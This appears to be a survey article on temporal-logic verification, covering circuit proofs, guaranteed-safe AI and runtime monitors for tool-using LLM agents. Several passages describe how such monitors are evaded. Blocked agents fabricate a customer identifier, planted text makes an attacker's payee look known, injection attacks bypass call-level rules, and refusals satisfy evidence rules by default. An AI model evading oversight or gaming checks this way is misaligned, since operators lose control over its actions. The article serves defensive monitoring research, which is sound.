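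| Type of property | Tasks | New method | nuXmv | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | Not supported |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 172 |
| Safety and liveness combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | Not supported |

The new method solved 554 tasks in total, slightly more than nuXmv's 540. Its greater advantage is speed. On 43% of the combined tasks, it was at least 100 times faster than the fastest classical tool. However, it solved none of the 16 liveness tasks from one design, while the 2024 method solved 15 of them. The designs come from textbooks, and Giacobbe and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other circuits.

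The approach also applies beyond circuits. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a general pattern in which a proof rule sets the conditions for proving a temporal formula, and a function that meets them, called a certificate, completes the proof. Ranking functions and invariants are certificates, as are Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a physical system settles into a stable state.

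### Language models that write parts of a proof

Language models can also help with larger industrial designs. Engineers often try to prove a safety property by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that no step from a state where it holds violates it. Many true properties fail this test because of states that the circuit can never reach. Engineers can fix this by adding helper assertions, which are further properties that exclude those states, but finding them can take an expert months.

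*From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (Ding, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to write helper assertions. A commercial proof engine must then prove every helper along with the original property, so a false helper cannot produce a proof. The final check also rejects any new assumption about the inputs, because an agent could otherwise "prove" that a buffer never overflows by assuming that no data arrives.

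The agents struggled most to work out which helper was missing. The engine's counterexamples came to about 603,000 tokens per run on some tasks, and most gave little guidance. Ding and colleagues therefore search for spurious loops, which are cycles of unreachable states where the property holds but from which a short path leads to a violation. Assuming that the property has held for any fixed number of steps doesn't rule out such a path, because the system can repeat the loop any number of times before leaving it, so only another helper can rule out the loop.

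Using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the system proved an average of 80.5% of the properties across 13 families of designs. The same model running as an ordinary coding agent proved 36.4%, and the best academic model checker proved 10.8%. On the five families of production circuits, adding the search for loops raised the average from 36.7% to 74.2%. All the properties were safety properties, so requirements such as fairness had to include a deadline.

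### What a guarantee about an AI system would need

A circuit's design is a precise model of the circuit, but an AI system that acts in the world has no ready-made model of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) still argues that highly capable AI systems should come with formal guarantees. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model.

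They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Test results also stop being informative if conditions change, if an adversary searches for weaknesses, or if the system can recognise tests and behave differently during them.

Andrew Dickson, in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the software, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. Even with a perfect model of the physics, a proof about a particular situation would need accurate data about how that situation starts. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in the talk *Formal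 Verification is Overrated* that someone using the framework still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on working out directly what could go wrong.

Both sides accept that a proof is relative to a model, but they disagree about whether anyone can build a good enough one. For LTL, "good enough" means that the model's runs include every run of the real system. A proof then applies to the real system because it covers every run of the model. The model may also contain runs that could never happen, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that, where feasible, allow for more than can really occur.

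However, a model that allows too much makes the proof impossible. If a model of the lunar lander allows wind of any force, some runs end in a crash whatever the network does. If the model limits the wind to 10 metres per second, the proof may succeed, but it does not cover a gust of 15. Someone has to choose the limit from measurements, and the guarantee can be no more reliable than that choice. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse and whose error can be measured. This could help where nobody can write a model by hand. But, as with testing, an error estimated from past data is informative only if future conditions resemble past ones.

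The propositions must also be correct. The pole-balancing formula in Hosseini and colleagues' paper is printed as G(θ ≤ ε ∧ |x| ≤ 1), where θ is the pole's angle and ε is the limit. It restricts the angle in only one direction, so a pole that falls the other way does not violate it. This may be a misprint for |θ| ≤ ε, but a solver could prove either version.

Concepts such as harm are much harder to turn into propositions. Dickson points out that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so it is unclear what one would have to prove to show that a chatbot never spreads misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is difficult to define and suggest using several specifications at once. A reply posted with Dickson's essay objects that advocates of formal proofs also have much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make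 certain pathogens, or AI hardware that works only inside a permitted area. The hardware rule is easy to write in LTL, as G(running → inside_area), but a proof of it would still depend on a position sensor that nobody can spoof.

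## Checking the action records of language-model agents

A monitor is a program that reads a trace step by step. It needs only a record of what an AI system has done so far, whereas a proof about the system needs a model of everything the system might encounter. Language-model agents leave a record of their actions because they act by calling tools, for example to look up an order, issue a refund or read a file. Each call has a name, arguments and a result, and the calls in order form a finite trace.

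Consider two rules for a customer service agent:

- The identity rule is that the agent checks the customer's identity before any refund: ¬refund W identity_checked.
- The file rule is that every opened file is eventually closed: G(open → F close).

As with requests and grants, one "close" can satisfy the rule for several open files. Tracking each file separately requires a variable: ∀f G(open(f) → F close(f)), where ∀f means "for every file f". LTL with such variables is called first-order LTL.

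### Verdicts on an unfinished run

At each step, a monitor gives one of three verdicts on a rule. "Violated" means no continuation can satisfy the rule, "satisfied" means every continuation does, and "undecided" means both outcomes are possible. Suppose the agent opens the customer's file and then proposes a refund without checking the customer's identity.

| Event | Identity rule | File rule |
|---|---|---|
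| The agent opens the file | Undecided | Undecided |
| The agent proposes a refund | Violated if the refund goes ahead | Undecided |
| The monitor blocks it, and the agent checks the identity | Satisfied | Undecided |
| The agent issues the refund | Satisfied | Undecided |
| The agent closes the file | Satisfied | Undecided |
| The session ends | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Before the tool runs, the monitor checks what the trace would be with the proposed refund added. The identity rule is a safety property, so no later identity check could repair that trace, and the monitor can block the call. The blocked refund never enters the actual trace, and the agent can carry on.

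The file rule stays undecided until the session ends. While the file is open, the agent could still close it, and after that it could open another and leave that one open. If the session ended right after the refund, the rule would be violated, but there would have been no forbidden call to block.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, split the verdict "undecided" into two, according to whether the rule would hold if the session ended now. An operator can then see which duties are still open. Their monitor rewrites each formula by progression, as LTL2Action does, so the work per step does not grow with the length of the record. The rewriting never reports a false violation, but it can report a real one late. For example, no trace satisfies F refund ∧ G ¬refund, but simple rewriting may not reduce this formula to "false".

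### Scoring and training with AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, used a single set of first-order rules to score finished runs, block calls during a run and train a model. Their rules can refer to values in the trace. If a tool returns the numbers 12, 7 and 30, the rule "the agent processes every number" becomes three ordinary checks, one for each number. Every rule has a weight, and the score for a run is

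compliance = 1 − (total weight of violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

For example, if five rules have weights 4, 3, 3, 3 and 1 and the agent breaks the first two, its compliance is 1 − 7/14 = 0.5.

The benchmark has 12 templates based on common work patterns. In one of them, the agent fetches a list, sends even numbers to one tool and odd numbers to another, and adds up the results. The tools have names like tool_a and do simple arithmetic, so prior knowledge helps little. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly in 2 to 50 calls and derives the rules from the record of those calls. Seven models did 360 runs each without any blocking.

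| What the rules check | Weight | Checks passed, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| The right branch | 2 | 65.2–100% |
| Arguments given in the prompt | 1.5 | 74.1–100% |
| Order of the whole sequence | 4 | 11.1–68.6% |
| Order of pairs of calls | 3 | 14.4–80.5% |
| Number of calls | 3 | 86.4–98.3% |
| Exact arguments, including computed ones | 1 | 68.1–99.6% |

Every model did worst on the sequence check, which requires the whole sequence of calls to follow the order of the reference trace, but this often did not affect the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of the sequence checks but was right in 94.4% of runs. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.874 compared with 0.735) but was right in only 43.3% of runs. A model that makes several independent calls at once can fail the sequence check harmlessly. But in a clinic, checking for allergies after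 prescribing a drug could be disastrous, so someone who knows the procedure has to decide which orderings matter.

The benchmark is also a weak test of temporal logic, because its rules use ready-made checks such as "these calls occur in this order" instead of the operators G, F or U. Combining these operators with the basic check Called(close) can give wrong results, because the paper defines Called(close) as true at every step if the agent calls that tool anywhere in the trace. A file rule built from it would accept a trace in which the agent closed the file before opening it. To avoid this, users would have to write their own check for whether the call happens at the current step.

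Elkoussy and Perez also compared two ways of blocking. "Block and warn" stops a call that breaks a rule, but lets it through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. "Soft block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table shows mean compliance.

| Model | No blocking | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
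| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning helped five models and slightly hurt the two that had scored highest without it. On average, it raised answer accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The soft block was the worst setting for three models (the paper's text gives four), because a run that ends early never makes the remaining calls. Outside a test, stopping halfway can do harm, for instance if an agent has cancelled one booking but not yet made its replacement.

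The training experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 300 examples of simpler procedures. Compliance made up half of the reward, while correctness of the answer and closeness to the reference trace made up a quarter each. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775. The average run fell from 50.5 tool calls to 9.1, because the untrained model had often cycled through the tools without making progress. On 39 tasks with patterns left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, so the model probably learned more than fixed sequences of calls. Because the reward also counted correct answers, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the compliance score. Accuracy stayed at 0% on tasks that combined nested loops with branching.

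### Rules that are true by default

A run can satisfy a rule without doing anything useful. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where certain functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories. Their evidence rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. This rule catches answers given from memory, even correct ones. Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs, but none of those answers satisfied the rule.

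They then told the models to answer only from evidence or refuse. The share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from 0% to 3.7% for Qwen3.5-397B and from 1.6% to 13.1% for Gemma-4-31B, but most of the increase came from refusals. A refusal satisfies the rule by default because it names no functions or files. One could add a rule that the answer must name something, but this would also penalise justified refusals.

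An agent that does nothing satisfies both the identity and file rules, so a compliance score means little unless it is reported with the share of tasks the agent completed.

### Checking a call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks calls as the model generates text. Its rules can use the results of earlier calls and query the database. In an online shop, the identity rule requires that before the agent retrieves an order, it must have looked up a user, the lookup must have succeeded, and the order must belong to that user. Without the last two conditions, a failed lookup or a lookup of a different customer would satisfy the rule.

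For each call, Agent-C works as follows:

- The language model proposes a call, and the program adds it to the record so far.
- A solver determines whether any way of finishing the run would satisfy all the rules.
- If there is one, the tool runs. Otherwise the program discards the call and the model tries again.
- After too many failed attempts, the model gets an error message.

This procedure lets the agent open a file, because a "close" could still follow. It blocks a refund without an identity check. With open models, the program can retract just the rejected call. With GPT-5 and Claude, it has to send the whole prompt again, because their providers do not reveal the probability of every possible next token. When the model tries to stop, the solver checks whether the run may end there. If a file is still open, the run ends with an error, and the guarantee of full compliance does not cover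 that run.

The tests used τ-bench, in which another language model plays the customers of a shop and an airline. Kamath and colleagues added 17 tasks for each business in which the customer wants something forbidden. The table shows how often the agents obeyed all the rules without Agent-C.

| Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| Airline, ordinary | 71.3% | 70.0% |
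| Shop, forbidden requests | 70.6% | 23.5% |
| Airline, forbidden requests | 78.4% | 47.1% |

With Agent-C, every figure in the table became 100%. Without it, the figures across all tasks were 83.7% for GPT-5 and 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A program that lets no violating call through should reach 100%, so this result mainly confirms that the software works.

Two other measures are more informative. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed within the rules rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, so the blocking did not hinder their work. The researchers also listed by hand the harmful actions for each forbidden request. Claude carried out these actions in 29.4% of the shop tasks without Agent-C, and neither model did so in any task with it. But zero failures in 17 tasks is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 16% on similar requests.

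The guarantee also assumes that nothing else changes the database between the solver's check and the tool call. If two agents handle the same order at once, one may change a fact that the solver has already checked for the other.

### Guidance and open duties

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that both blocks calls and suggests a call that would bring the task closer to completion, since blocking alone does not tell the agent what to do instead. As in reactive synthesis, the system treats the run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines their results. It blocks any call that would make a violation unavoidable, even if the call itself breaks no rule.

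The systems differ most in how they handle duties that are still open when the agent wants to stop.

| System | When it checks | If a duty is still open at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | Before each call and after the run | Lowers the score |
| Agent-C | As the model generates a call | Ends the run with an error |
| Xiao and colleagues' contracts | Before each call and after the run | Reminds the agent, then records a failure |
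| MENTOR | Before each call or as the model generates it | Blocks the "done" call |

Treating "done" as a call makes the file rule partly enforceable, because the agent cannot finish properly while a file is open. However, this does not force the agent to close the file.

Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract, which separates what the environment must provide from what the agent must do. If the company's system supplies invalid authorisations, for example, the monitor does not attribute the fault to the agent. They tested the contracts with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer service procedures. Without the procedure, the model completed 91% of permitted tasks and correctly held back on 32% of forbidden ones. Putting the procedure in the prompt gave 64% and 94%, and having a second language model judge each call gave 24% and 98%. Using the contracts gave 90% and 98%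 and added about 0.14 seconds per task.

Results from other systems are less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies, including one that also used τ-bench. The monitor in that study blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, they often found another unsafe route, such as making up a customer's identifier. Agent-C's conditions on the lookup leave less room for this, which may partly explain its better results. The review gives the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each of those seven rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

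### False alarms on recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used an existing monitor to test general rules on recordings from two collections of attacks, without running any agent. In AgentDojo, agents encounter hostile instructions hidden in the data they read. STAC has 483 sequences of calls that look harmless individually but do damage together.

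Each of their five rules requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The rule for deletion is essentially G(delete → P approved). The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC sequences and 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

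If one run in a hundred were a successful attack, 10,000 runs would produce about 70 correct alarms and 2,900 false ones. That is far too many false alarms for automatic blocking. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules only to select runs for people to review.

On AgentDojo's records, a list of risky words would have given the same verdicts as the deletion rule, largely because no run contains an approval. The user gives one instruction and never speaks again, so P approved is always false and the rule amounts to "never delete anything". In τ-bench, customers can reply, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain the customer's permission before the agent changes anything. But those runs have no labelled attacks, so they cannot be used to measure detection.

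A more specific rule did better by flagging a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account data. It lowered the share of harmless banking runs with a false alarm from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across recordings from many models the rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 runs and added none.

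The payee rule also gives attackers a reason to tamper with the record. An attacker could make a new payee look familiar by planting text in the data that the agent reads. This defeated the rule in 94% of the runs it had flagged. The researchers fixed this by counting a payee as known only if it came from a lookup the agent itself had made. Detection and false alarms stayed the same. The fix would not help if the attacker controlled the lookup tool.

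One of the five general rules raised an alarm before the last harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. A live monitor might have stopped these attacks, but a recording cannot show what the agent would have tried next.

The results depend heavily on the choice of rules. On R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues' contracts flagged 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe. But Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from the benchmark's own list of risks, so the contracts may do much worse on risks that are not on the list.

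### Harm that breaks no rule

Consider this run:

open account file ; check identity ; refund $5,000 ; send message ; close account file

The record satisfies both the identity rule and the file rule, so its compliance is 100%. But the order might have been worth only $50, making the refund too large, and the message might contain another customer's home address. A limit on refunds would catch the overpayment. A rule about calls and their sequence can't detect the privacy breach, because that depends on what the message means. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the STAC cases are harmful because of what a text says.

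A rule also cannot use information that the record leaves out. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In one run the money goes to a supplier, and in the other it goes to an account named by an attacker. If the trace contains only tool names, the two runs have identical traces, so every formula gives the same result for both. Some attacks involve no harmful call, such as those that only change the agent's written answer. Attacks without a harmful call made up 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that Xiao and colleagues' contracts missed.

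Low compliance can be misleading too. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, 97% to 99% of the Claude 3.7 runs that reached the right result broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. An unweighted count of violations treats this the same as an unauthorised refund. A monitor also enforces each formula as written, including any mistake in its translation from English.

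### Requirements that compare several runs

Some requirements cannot be checked from a single run, even if the record is complete. Suppose an assistant can read a confidential file and also answers questions from outsiders. Its answers must not depend on the file's contents. In the simplest case, the file contains either 0 or 1, and the assistant answers either 0 or 1.

| System | Answer if the secret is 0 | Answer if the secret is 1 | Leaks the secret |
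|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | 1 | 1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |

C's run with secret 0 is also a run of A, and its run with secret 1 is also a run of B. Any formula true of every run of A and B is therefore true of every run of C. Because an LTL formula is evaluated on one trace at a time, no LTL formula can hold for both safe systems and fail for C, which leaks the secret.

Requirements on a whole set of runs are called hyperproperties. Elkoussy and Perez point out that first-order LTL cannot express them either. Their example is a requirement that tool calls running in parallel do not interfere with one another.

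A tester can look for leaks by running the agent with different secrets and the same questions, then comparing the answers. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so this takes many runs with each secret. A monitor that has access to only one run must enforce a stricter rule, such as G(read_secret → G ¬send_outside). This rule blocks every outside message after the agent reads the secret, including messages unrelated to it.
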